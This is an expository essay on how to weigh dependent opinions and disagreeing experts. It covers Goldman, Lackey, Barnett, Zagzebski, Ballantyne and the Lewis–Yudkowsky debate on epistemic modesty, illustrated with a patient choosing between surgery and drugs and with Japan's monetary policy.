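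The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide to votes. For the judges whose evidence is sometimes misleading, r is 0.125, so no number of them should be worth more than eight judges with unrelated errors. A majority of nine judges with unrelated errors would be right 73% of the time, close to the crowd's 75%.

Estimating r is much harder than using it, because you need a good number of past questions whose answers are now known, and philosophers have few of those. Some philosophers argue that disagreement in their subject should make everyone sceptical, and critics reply that a majority can be more reliable than its members. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, neither side had estimated how much dependence reduces a majority's reliability.

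### Do followers add anything?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, purely because he believes it. A newcomer choosing between the guru and a rival expert shouldn't be swayed by the number of followers. Goldman says the same about a rumour you hear from four people who all accepted it uncritically. Once you know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement gives you no further evidence, because she was certain to agree whether he was right or wrong.

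In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt quote Kelly's remark that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Elga thought it "completely uncontroversial" that another opinion should move you only to the extent that it is independent of those you have already counted.

In 2013 Lackey disputed this. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, sets out Lackey's argument with a story about cheating in a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic, and you can see their answers. Beth and Chad have the same answer and Anna has a different one, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems obvious that Beth and Chad's answer should now count as one opinion against Anna's.

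Lackey thinks whether Chad's agreement counts depends on how he copied Beth's answer. If he looked it over before accepting it, his agreement is some evidence that it contains no obvious mistake. If he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, you have at least learned that someone else trusts her. If he would have copied anything, his belief is irrational, so he isn't Beth's peer and you can ignore him for that reason. Lackey concludes that among peers, even a completely dependent opinion can count.

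Barnett answers that this last step works only if peers must be equally rational. If they need only be equally likely to be right, as Elga has it, a mindless copier is Beth's peer, but his answer is still worthless. Barnett also gives an example in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. One woman uses its head movements, which are equally reliable. She says the chicken is female, and the millions all say it is male. You should be 50% confident that it is male, because the millions were bound to agree with one another.

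On Barnett's account, you should ask how well you could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, so that Beth's answer alone makes you 83% confident. If you were certain that Chad would give the same answer as Beth, his agreement leaves you at 83%. If they worked separately, the chance that both are right is 25/36 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36, so their agreement makes you 25/26, or 96%, confident. Now suppose Chad copies Beth but has an even chance of catching any mistake she makes. They agree whenever she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so their agreement makes you 10/11, or 91%, confident. Barnett accepts that Lackey is right about this last case.

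Agreement can be unpredictable and still not support the answer. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, but otherwise copies it. When he agrees with her, you learn only that he didn't roll a six. Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be between people who merely worked separately. If Beth and Chad have complementary skills and rarely go wrong on the same kind of problem, you can be very confident when they agree.

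This is a helpful way to think about science, where nobody can check everything they rely on. Alves and Posselt point out that if dependent opinions counted for nothing, it would be hard to see why a layperson should follow the majority of experts, who constantly rely on each other's work. A chemist's acceptance of a colleague's result can still count for something, because she might have noticed if it clashed with her own experiments. When someone has been persuaded by a colleague's argument, Barnett suggests asking how likely she was to accept a bad argument from the same colleague. If the colleague is very charismatic, the persuaded person's agreement may add little.

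### Counting the same opinion twice

A highly reliable opinion can still add nothing to the evidence you already have. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends who have worked separately and adopts the most popular answer. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right 93% of the time, more often than any of them. She is the best person to ask if you can ask only one, but if you have already heard from her friends, her answer gives you no new evidence.

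Lewis describes how an average can be distorted when some opinions already reflect others. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie are peers who, before considering anyone else's opinion, give a claim probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already talked to Adam and moved to 0.6, while Adam hasn't moved, Charlie will average 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4 and get 0.60, which counts Adam's initial opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time.

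The distortion gets worse if more people join. Suppose seven more peers arrive one at a time, each with an impression of 0.4, and each averages it with the credences already reported. All seven end up at 0.60. A visitor would find ten people who all think the claim is more likely true than false, with an average credence of 0.62. Yet from their own reading, nine of the ten thought it was probably false, and the average of all ten impressions is 0.44.

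Everyone except Adam gave each peer equal weight, and the average was still too high. To avoid this, Lewis proposes that people usually tell others their impressions, which are more useful to anyone combining opinions, and rely on their all-things-considered credences themselves.

### Speaking in turn

Economists call a related problem an information cascade: people stop revealing what they know because they are sensibly following those who went before. Suppose the 101 judges give their verdicts aloud, one after another. Guilt and innocence seemed equally likely before the trial. Each judge's own reading of the case is right 60% of the time, and the judges' errors are unrelated. Each judge hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and a judge who is torn goes with her own reading.

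If the first two judges both say "guilty", the third can tell that both read the case that way. If her own reading is "innocent", she has two readings against one, so she says "guilty" too. But she would have said "guilty" whatever she thought, so the fourth judge learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

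A cascade therefore starts as soon as such a pair of judges agrees. Both are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, so the cascade is right 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the time. A secret vote by the same judges would be right 98% of the time. The other 99 verdicts add no evidence to the two that started the cascade, though they may look like overwhelming support.

If the judges stated their own readings along with their verdicts, later judges could count the readings, and the group would lose nothing by speaking in turn. Even one such statement helps. If the fourth judge says "guilty" but admits that her own reading was "innocent", a fifth who also leans toward innocence will be torn and will say so.

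People who have discussed a question can't fully remove the discussion's influence by reporting their impressions, because their colleagues' arguments may have changed how the evidence looks to them. That influence may be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that discussion gives each person more information but makes the information within the group less varied. A committee can benefit from both the initial variety and the discussion by asking members to write down their credences before and after they talk.

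### What an outsider can check

An outsider can seldom measure how far experts' errors are related, and can't infer it from how much they agree. Two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if neither has influenced the other. Their past mistakes are more revealing. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about one question in 36, but if one copies the other, they will both be wrong on one in six.

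Where no such record exists, an outsider can still look at how people became experts and what they rely on. Goldman notes that established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that those authorities consider fundamental. So experts may agree on the fundamentals partly because they had to in order to be certified. Agreement counts for more if people from a neighbouring discipline, with different training, reach the same answer by another method.

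Readers can also easily follow references to see whether reviews share the same evidence. If forty review articles rely on the same two clinical trials, their agreement makes it unlikely that the reviewers misread the trials, but does little to rule out a flaw in the trials themselves. Funding can be another shared source of error, so readers should check whether teams with different sponsors get the same results. Still, as Lewis says, even a drug company that wants a favourable study will find it easier to get one if the drug works. So an outsider should give studies from one sponsor less weight, but usually not zero.

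Selection into a field is harder to see. Lewis observes that most philosophers are atheists, while most philosophers of religion are theists. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. Suppose that 20% of philosophy students are theists and that a theist is ten times as likely as an atheist to specialise in religion. About 71% of the specialists would then be theists even if nobody had changed their mind. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider could ask the specialists what they believed before they began, and count how many have since moved in each direction.

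## How can a non-specialist tell which experts to follow?

A patient who has to choose a treatment can't investigate how a whole profession formed its opinions. Suppose a scan shows that Helen has a narrowed artery in her neck, though she feels well. A surgeon recommends an operation. He cites a trial in which 5% of the patients who had the operation suffered a stroke within five years, against 10% of those who took drugs alone. A neurologist recommends drugs alone, because newer ones seem to work about as well as surgery did in that trial. Helen's neighbour, a statistician, reads the papers and says that the surgeon's 5% leaves out strokes during the operation or in the month after it, and that the patients in studies of the newer drugs may have been healthier to begin with.

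In *Experts*, Goldman calls the problem of choosing between two disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none she trusts, and must decide before she could become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman is less pessimistic, and compares the novice to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that might help a novice judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

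### Arguments and replies

Goldman calls many of an expert's premises esoteric, meaning that a novice can't judge whether they are true. Helen can't tell whether the newer drugs stabilise the deposits in her artery. Other statements are exoteric, which means she can check them. She can find out from the paper or the surgeon whether the 5% includes strokes around the time of the operation. If it doesn't, and another 3% of the patients had a stroke then, the advantage of surgery shrinks from five percentage points to two.

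Even where Helen can't follow the argument, she can watch how the experts handle each other's objections. Goldman thinks that if the surgeon has an answer to everything the neurologist says, and the neurologist never has an answer to him, Helen has some reason to believe that the surgeon knows more. Goldman also mentions quick and fluent replies as a sign, but warns that well-coached witnesses give those too. Helen must also be able to tell an answer from a change of subject. Suppose the surgeon responds to the complaint about missing strokes by saying that his own patients rarely have complications. This sounds like an answer, and it may well be relevant to Helen, but it doesn't correct the figure from the trial.

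### Colleagues and credentials

Helen could ask how many other specialists favour surgery. But even a large majority may be weak evidence if its members would all have made the same mistake, as with the judges who shared misleading evidence. Goldman concludes that when experts are divided, the smaller group can deserve more trust if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the principle about dependence behind this argument. A novice seldom knows enough about the experts' reliability or independence to compare the groups. Helen also has to decide whom to count. If most surgeons favour the operation and most neurologists favour drugs, the majority view will depend on which profession she asks.

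Credentials are much easier to check. A medical licence and a hospital post rule out impostors, but both of Helen's doctors have them. Credentials also show mainly that a person has learned what the profession accepts, so they are no protection if the profession is wrong. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique, which cast serious doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials. Helen's family doctor may be able to tell her more. He could say which specialist he would choose for himself, and he has probably seen how some of their patients fared. But he may know them only by reputation, in which case he is just passing on the same general opinion.

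### Interests and biases

If exactly one of two witnesses has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other. Goldman adds that interests can also distort an honest opinion, and cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. A reader could therefore learn little about a drug from the lack of an unfavourable conclusion in a company-sponsored analysis, since 95% of such analyses lacked one. Bias may not explain the whole gap, though, because companies may have paid mostly for analyses of the drugs they expected to do well.

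Helen can often find out who paid for a study, but both her doctors may have something to gain. The surgeon earns money by operating, and the neurologist may have taken fees from a drug company. An expert with no financial interest may still be biased. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline. For instance, researchers competing for funds might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence. Helen would find this very hard to detect, because the people she would naturally ask would share the bias.

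### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of the experts' answers because esoteric questions, which only specialists can answer, can later become exoteric, meaning that novices can answer them too. Someone without training can't work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. Similarly, you can see that an air conditioner works again after a repair you couldn't have specified yourself. Such success is hard to explain as luck when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks a medicine. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

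This works much better for repairs than for prevention, because nobody can point to the strokes that a treatment prevented. Suppose the surgeon's advice halves the five-year risk, from 10% to 5%, and each doctor has followed 40 patients for five years. There is still about a one-in-four chance that the surgeon's patients have had at least as many strokes as the neurologist's. And if his patients did better, that might be because he operates only on people fit enough for surgery. A proper trial solves both problems by following many patients and assigning treatments at random, but Helen would have to know how to read it, and the three experts disagree about that.

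### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

If Helen does find an expert she has good reason to trust, should her own reasons still count? Linda Zagzebski argues in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that they shouldn't. On Zagzebski's pre-emption view, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, the fact that the expert believes something replaces Helen's other reasons for or against believing it. She still remembers those reasons but stops using them, much as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without considering how much of a hurry she is in.

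The main argument for this view is about track records. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no medical questions and Helen is right about 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those cases. Helen will be right 90% of the time if she always follows him, but only 82.5% of the time if she overrules him in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen at random. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People bet on green in about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

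Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that you can follow an expert every time without discarding your own reasons, by giving his opinion so much weight that it always outweighs them. Multiplying odds would do this in Helen's case. The doctor's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and hers are 3 to 2, so she should be 93% confident in his answer when they agree and 86% confident when they don't. She accepts his answer both times, as pre-emption recommends, but her confidence is more accurate than if she had stayed at 90% throughout. Lackey adds that Helen could do even better by following the doctor except when she knows he is wrong. If he mixed up her file with someone else's on one question in a hundred, and she always noticed, she would be right 91% of the time.

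But people may overestimate how often they know such things. Lackey herself quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that if you suspect your judgment is biased, your further deliberation may be biased too. So pre-emption could be good advice for someone who weighs evidence badly, even if weighing it is better in principle.

Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* offers a different defence, based on what trust involves. Parents who trust a babysitter think her trustworthiness gives them a reason not to put cameras all over the house. Likewise, if a man says "trust me" and you believe him, he can't complain that you didn't examine the rest of the evidence, though he could if he had only offered you good evidence. Keren seems right that trusting someone means forgoing some checks. But he also points out that experts can't create reasons as lawmakers can. A law telling everyone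 to drive on the left gives drivers a new reason to do so. If the surgeon has no good reason to think the operation is safe, he only misleads Helen by telling her it is. That makes it all the more important for her to check whom she trusts.

### When an expert says something outrageous

Zagzebski says that a physician's instruction pre-empts your own decision as long as you regard him as an authority. If he tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you may stop regarding him as one, because you are surer that you shouldn't take so many pills than that he is a good guide to your health. Lackey objects that the instruction seems outrageous only when you compare it with everything else you know about pills, and that comparing is a kind of weighing. She also describes a churchgoer whose pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If the churchgoer grew up among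 people who never question the pastor, she may go on treating him as an authority, and Zagzebski then has to say that the churchgoer is rational to believe him.

Lackey treats an expert as an adviser whose word you weigh with the rest of your evidence. You can then reject both claims because so much else counts against them. This view explains the pills case more naturally. It helps the churchgoer less than it seems to, since almost everything she has heard about women may have come from the same community.

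Weighing an expert's advice against what you already believe can also mislead you, because good advice can sound outrageous. Doctors treat some peanut allergies by feeding the patient small but increasing amounts of peanut, which a sensible person might refuse based on what she already knew about allergies. This case differs from the four thousand pills an hour in what the patient can check. Anyone can work out, without medical training, that four thousand pills an hour is more than one a second, which is impossible. The peanut treatment only conflicts with a layperson's rough idea of how allergies work, which deserves little weight against a specialist's understanding.

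The more serious problem with pre-emption for Helen is that she has two doctors. If each doctor's opinion replaces her other reasons, she has nothing left with which to choose between them. Lackey's view at least lets her count both opinions and the statistician's criticisms. Lackey also thinks experts should be able to answer questions about their judgments. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. The oncologist knows that the diagnosis is right but can't answer questions about it. Lackey suggests that even when we can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, we can tell which is better at explaining the issues and listening to our concerns. That is true, but Helen wants to avoid a stroke, and the doctor who explains things better may be wrong about how to prevent one.

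Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems that are more accurate than specialists at a narrow task, such as reading scans. Their accuracy strengthens the track-record argument. But Lange thinks the objections become stronger too, because a doctor facing a question beyond his expertise may hesitate or contradict himself, while a system that returns only a verdict gives no such warning. He therefore recommends weighing the output with one's other reasons. In practice, his rule is to defer unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or system disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't take into account. This is close to pre-emption with exceptions, and the same exceptions would work just as well for human experts.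 For instance, Helen can't simply defer to the surgeon, because a comparably reliable neurologist disagrees with him.

### Judging outside one's field

The surgeon might tell Helen to ignore her neighbour, who has never treated a patient. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the word "trespassers" for people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another, where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested such doses and didn't find the benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne thinks that discovering you have trespassed is higher-order evidence against your judgment, and usually a reason to be less confident.

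Ballantyne reviews psychological research suggesting that skills carry over to a new field less than people expect, though trespassers often assume that theirs will. In one study, experimenters mixed a trick question in with ordinary math problems. They told middle school students that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters of the students gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in problems like this. Skills do sometimes carry over when two problems have the same underlying structure. Boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after experimenters changed its depth.

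By this test, some of the statistician's criticisms are much stronger than others. Leaving out early strokes makes an operation look better than it is, whichever artery is involved, so he is well qualified to object to it. If he went on to say that Helen shouldn't have surgery, he would also be judging the state of her artery and the skill of her surgeon, and he knows very little about either.

But the doctors may be trespassing as well. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes geology and climatology as well as palaeontology. Deciding whether Helen should have the operation takes knowledge of surgery, drugs and the interpretation of trials, and perhaps none of the three experts is competent in all of these. Ballantyne accepts that trespassing is everywhere, and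 recommends that people either learn the other field or confine their confident answers to narrower questions. This is sensible advice for the experts, but it doesn't tell Helen which of them to believe, since all three would have to become less confident.

Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, argues that experts are entitled to cross boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who decides who is a trespasser. Ballantyne's examples include the biologist Richard Dawkins writing about religion, but it is debatable whether religion belongs to philosophers. The surgeon can accuse the statistician of trespassing on medicine, and the statistician can reply that the surgeon trespassed on statistics by citing the trial. A novice who listened only to a field's recognised specialists would miss the sort of criticism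 that outsiders are best placed to make.

Ballantyne suggests that perhaps we should never trespass alone, and that people from different fields should test their answers on one another. He acknowledges that a non-expert would still face the old problem of recognising a good collaborator. Helen could still make some use of the idea by asking all three experts to write down how many patients in the trial had a stroke within a month of the operation, and what difference that makes to the comparison with drugs. If the surgeon, the neurologist and the statistician agree on those figures despite their different training and interests, she has better reason to rely on them than on any one expert's advice about what to do.

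## Can an outsider know better than a whole field?

Helen's doctors disagreed, so she would have an expert on her side whatever she decided, but an outsider who thinks most of a field is wrong may have none. In 2017 two writers published opposite advice for such outsiders. Lewis thinks they should almost always side with the field. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that they can sometimes know better, and that economics can help them work out when. Both were writing partly for the rationalist community, a loose, mostly online movement of people who try to reason better by studying probability and cognitive bias. Yudkowsky, who works on AI and decision theory, helped found it. Lewis thinks its members are far too sure of themselves.

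### One vote for yourself

Lewis says that in almost all cases your credence should depend on the credences of your peers and superiors, and that your own conviction should count no more than any other peer's. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.9, and 99 peers who have studied it have an average credence of 0.2. If everyone counts equally, your credence should become 0.207, however convincing your argument still seems to you.

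Lewis starts with a mother who plans to make easy money by betting that Google's share price will fall. Her family could tell her, without knowing anything about Google, that she would be betting against hedge funds with better information and that few amateur traders make much money. Lewis wants people to apply the same reasoning to their own opinions.

His main argument involves an outside observer. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and they have told each other everything they noticed about one of them. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver hasn't seen the tree, but he knows their credences and that they are peers. Lewis thinks he should settle on 0.6. Suppose Adam and Beatrice disagree in exactly this way about 10,000 trees. If they are equally accurate, 60% of the trees must be oaks, so Oliver has the right figure and each of them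 is off by 0.2. (This measures accuracy by the average squared gap between credence and truth, which grows equally as a credence moves above or below the true share of oaks.)

Adam might compromise by moving only to 0.7, because he has examined the leaves and Oliver hasn't. He should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the tree is an oak. Oliver could sell him one for every tree, collect $7,000 and pay out $6,000.

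Adam does worse by using information that Oliver lacks, and Lewis's explanation is that Adam counts this information twice. Adam's 0.8 already sums up what he made of the leaves, and he used it when he averaged it with Beatrice's 0.4. If he then moves the average back toward 0.8 because of the leaves, he counts them again. Lewis thinks any hybrid of the two approaches that departs from equal weight makes this mistake.

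The argument works when Oliver knows everything that bears on who is the better judge. But suppose that during their discussion Beatrice mixed up two kinds of leaf. Adam would then have a reason to trust her less this time, and Oliver would want to hear about it before settling on 0.6. Imagining an observer is a good way to stop yourself from favouring your own opinion, as long as you imagine telling him everything relevant. (Lewis also admits that simple averaging is only approximately right.)

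When the other people are experts, Lewis gives his own impression even less weight, just as a sundial adds almost nothing once you have read an atomic clock. His rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Someone who comes to favour one school of macroeconomics after several months of study should therefore stay about as unsure as before, since an observer would hardly change his mind on hearing that another amateur had joined that school.

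People still need some judgment of their own to decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or which group a third party with access to both believed. The American and German governments both acted as though the physicists were right. But Lewis concedes that the more of this checking people have to do, the closer they come to judging the question themselves.

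### "How are you better?"

People who overrule experts often explain the experts' supposed error by saying, for example, that economists are ideologues or that drug researchers serve their sponsors. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation, because it accounts for an opinion without assuming it is true. Lewis asks anyone who offers one, "How are you better?"

If the experts have a poor record of prediction but yours is no better, you are at most level with them in that respect, and they still know more about the subject. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too. Even a bias that affects only the experts may not be enough reason to trust an amateur over them. Experts whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% because of bias are still a better guide than an unbiased amateur who is right 65% of the time. And if you are better than the professionals, a third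 group may be better than you. Someone who has lost faith in professional philosophers of consciousness should find out what other intelligent people who have thought hard about consciousness believe.

Lewis especially criticises people who think a well-known argument settles a question. A student who has taken introductory economics may conclude that a minimum wage must cost low-paid workers their jobs, because employers won't pay people more than their work is worth. Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists who were about evenly divided over whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers, but leaned in favour of it overall. They all know the textbook argument, so presumably they know something the student doesn't.

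An outsider may instead have private evidence, such as new data or a new idea. Lewis agrees that someone has to be first, but says that most people who think they have overturned a consensus are mistaken. Often the experts already know the point and consider it weak. If the evidence is powerful, it should persuade them once they see it, so your credence should be your best forecast of what they would think after seeing it. You can test the forecast by showing them the evidence. If their views change much less than you expected, you should conclude that the evidence was weaker than you thought.

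This test assumes that the experts respond to good arguments, which is often what the outsider doubts. Lewis finds it suspiciously convenient when someone who has failed to persuade a field decides that the field is biased. He is surely right about most such people. But if a field did ignore good arguments, a person who followed his advice would struggle to find out. Yudkowsky thinks one can often predict where this will happen by looking at the incentives of people in the field.

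### Efficient, exploitable and inadequate

Yudkowsky would give the same advice as Lewis to the mother who wants to bet against Google. He thinks the relative short-term prices of heavily traded shares are the best estimates human civilization produces. Thousands of well-paid people search for mistakes in them, and anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. Economists call a price efficient if you can't predict which way it will move on average.

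An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later for less. Nobody can do this with a particular house. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are convinced that prices can only rise. Ten thousand shrewd investors expect a fall, but they can only stay away, and the optimists keep bidding until half of them give up. Prices are then too high, and an ordinary person may know this but can't profit from it. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable. An underpriced house would be exploitable, since anyone could buy it and sell it later at a profit, which is why such bargains are rare.

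Outside markets, he asks whether a system is adequate, meaning that people have already taken the easy opportunities to achieve a particular goal. Medicine would be inadequate at saving lives cheaply if there were a well-known way to save 10,000 people for $10 each and nobody used it. A system can be adequate for one goal and inadequate for another.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision don't benefit from getting it right. Sometimes they can't reliably get information that others have. For example, nurses may know which surgeon makes the most mistakes, while the patients choosing a surgeon do not. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing alone, although they could all do better by changing together.

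He illustrates the last of these with a simplified picture of academic research. Researchers want citations, and the people who award grants want prestige. Some project would do enormous good but bring little of either. A researcher who cares only about doing good can't get a grant for it, and a funder with the same motive can't find a qualified researcher willing to do it. Nobody does the project, even though everyone involved may be intelligent and know that it is worthwhile.

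One possible answer to Lewis's question is that the outsider has different incentives from the researchers, so he needn't be cleverer than they are. But incentives more easily explain why people leave useful work undone than why they believe something false. The researchers in the example have no mistaken opinion about the neglected project. Lewis similarly distinguishes a surprising absence of expertise from a surprising error by experts. He says public health specialists generally know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine by itself. An outsider who reads carefully about a neglected question may soon catch up with the few people who have studied it. But to overrule specialists on a question they have studied closely, he needs a reason to think their incentives have distorted their beliefs.

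### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example is his criticism of Japan's monetary policy. In a footnote, he called the policy deranged because the central bank was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, since he isn't an economist and Japan's ageing population or heavy regulation might explain its slow growth. He replied that he had read economists' blogs and worked out which bloggers to trust, including Scott Sumner, partly because he had seen them make correct predictions. It didn't surprise him that the central bank could be making an expensive mistake, because its governors received no bonus when the economy grew and nobody else could correct the mistake. Nobody could profit by predicting its effects either, because share prices already reflected them.

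Less than a month later, the Bank began creating money on a huge scale under a new governor. Yudkowsky writes that Japan's output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. Matthew Barnett (2023) checked this against official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. (He is not the Barnett who wrote about copied exam answers.) Output had not been falling, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change of trend afterwards. Prices showed no substantial, sustained rise before 2022, although the Bank was aiming for 2% inflation. Barnett concludes that the figures don't vindicate Yudkowsky in the way Yudkowsky claimed, but he doesn't say that creating more money was a mistake.

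The Bank later estimated that the easing had raised GDP by between 1.3% and 1.8% (investingLive, *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps*, 2024) and inflation by up to 0.7 percentage points (Bloomberg, *Japan stimulus staved off years of deflation, BOJ study says*, 2024). But it conceded that the easing hadn't been effective enough to anchor inflation at 2% (Kihara and Yamazaki, *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, 2024). The Bank was judging its own work, and *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (Arab News, 2024) reports complaints that it had failed to analyse the side effects adequately.

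These estimates suggest that Yudkowsky was right about which way policy should move but exaggerated how much it mattered when he spoke of trillions of dollars. Japan produces very roughly $5 trillion a year, so if output was higher by 1.3% to 1.8% each year, the gain would take more than a decade to reach one trillion. Sumner thought the policy had helped, but he too called "trillions" excessive. A bolder policy might have achieved more, but in that case the Bank never properly tested Yudkowsky's advice.

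It is also doubtful that Yudkowsky was overruling a field. Well-known economists, including Nobel laureates and Ben Bernanke, had criticised the Bank of Japan, and Japanese governments had urged it to create more money. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says it is far easier to pick the right side in a dispute between experts than to make an original contribution, just as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a race than to win it. Even so, Sumner is more modest about his own opinions than Yudkowsky is about them. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says that a dictator who shared his views should still follow the consensus on economic policy, because he can see no objective reason to favour his own view over that of fellow economist Paul Krugman.

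### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

The other example is Yudkowsky's wife, who had severe seasonal depression. Doctors often treat this by having patients sit in front of a bright lamp. She had tried it for an hour a day without success, but a winter trip to Chile had helped. Yudkowsky reasoned that if sunlight worked and a small lamp didn't, she might need far more light at home. He searched online, found no study of the idea, and hung 130 LED bulbs in their living room and her bedroom for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter but partly returned in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

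Yudkowsky didn't think medical research was thorough enough to assume that someone had already tested such a simple treatment, and the experiment was cheap. A skeptic might have argued that doctors would already recommend the treatment if it worked, since so many people stood to benefit. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, about 7% of people have severe seasonal depression and half of patients don't respond to ordinary lamps, so a better treatment could help around 3% of Americans, or some nine million people.

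The result is weak evidence that bright light works in general, because it comes from one patient who knew she was receiving the treatment. Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably, though he expects it to work often enough to be worth trying. The experiment was sensible even for someone who thought it would probably fail, since it risked only some money and effort. Lewis could agree with most of this. He accepts that people may know what has helped their own back pain, and objects only when they tell everyone else that doctors know nothing about backs.

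### Against modesty as a general rule

Yudkowsky also argues that modest people ignore information about themselves. As he reconstructs their reasoning, they note that many people who consider themselves unusually good thinkers are cranks. They then refuse to count anything that sets them apart from the cranks, since cranks also believe they are different. He applies the same reasoning to dreamers, who often think they are awake. If a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, this reasoning implies that you should be only 67% sure you are awake now. That is absurd, because you have plenty of evidence that you are awake, and that evidence is no weaker just because a dreamer might claim to have it too.

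The argument refutes a rule that ignores everything distinctive about a person, but Lewis's rule is less extreme. He asks debunkers how they are better, and he would accept some answers, such as a superior record of predictions in the field, but not one that only the debunker found convincing. Studying cognitive bias is an answer somewhere between these two. Yudkowsky counts his years of practice at it as a reason to expect better results than people who haven't made the effort. An observer would agree that the practice was relevant but would want evidence that it had improved his results.

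Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, given that most of humanity does. This is a serious problem for the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed treating the average opinion of humanity as his default on most issues. Lewis can avoid it because he gives more weight to better-informed people and less to beliefs copied from others. Carl Shulman, who had suggested several hard cases to Lewis, thought Lewis would have to either accept absurd credences or quietly abandon strong modesty. Lewis answered with a list of credences, none of them absurd, that puts theism at about 0.1, cold fusion at one in 100,000 and extrasensory perception at one in a million. But to reach 0.1 for theism, he had to decide how far to discount ordinary believers and philosophers of religion, and someone who discounted them differently could end up at 0.5. Lewis admits that such adjustments leave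 plenty of room to arrive at the answer one already wanted.

Lewis could ask what stops a crank from using Yudkowsky's method. Yudkowsky answers that nothing does, and that no advice about reasoning is safe from people determined to misuse it. He also defers to particular individuals. His colleague Anna Salamon heard all his reasons for a plan, still disagreed, and turned out to be right. After that, he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. He rejects only the idea that everyone should treat everyone else this way by default.

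### How many fields, and which ones?

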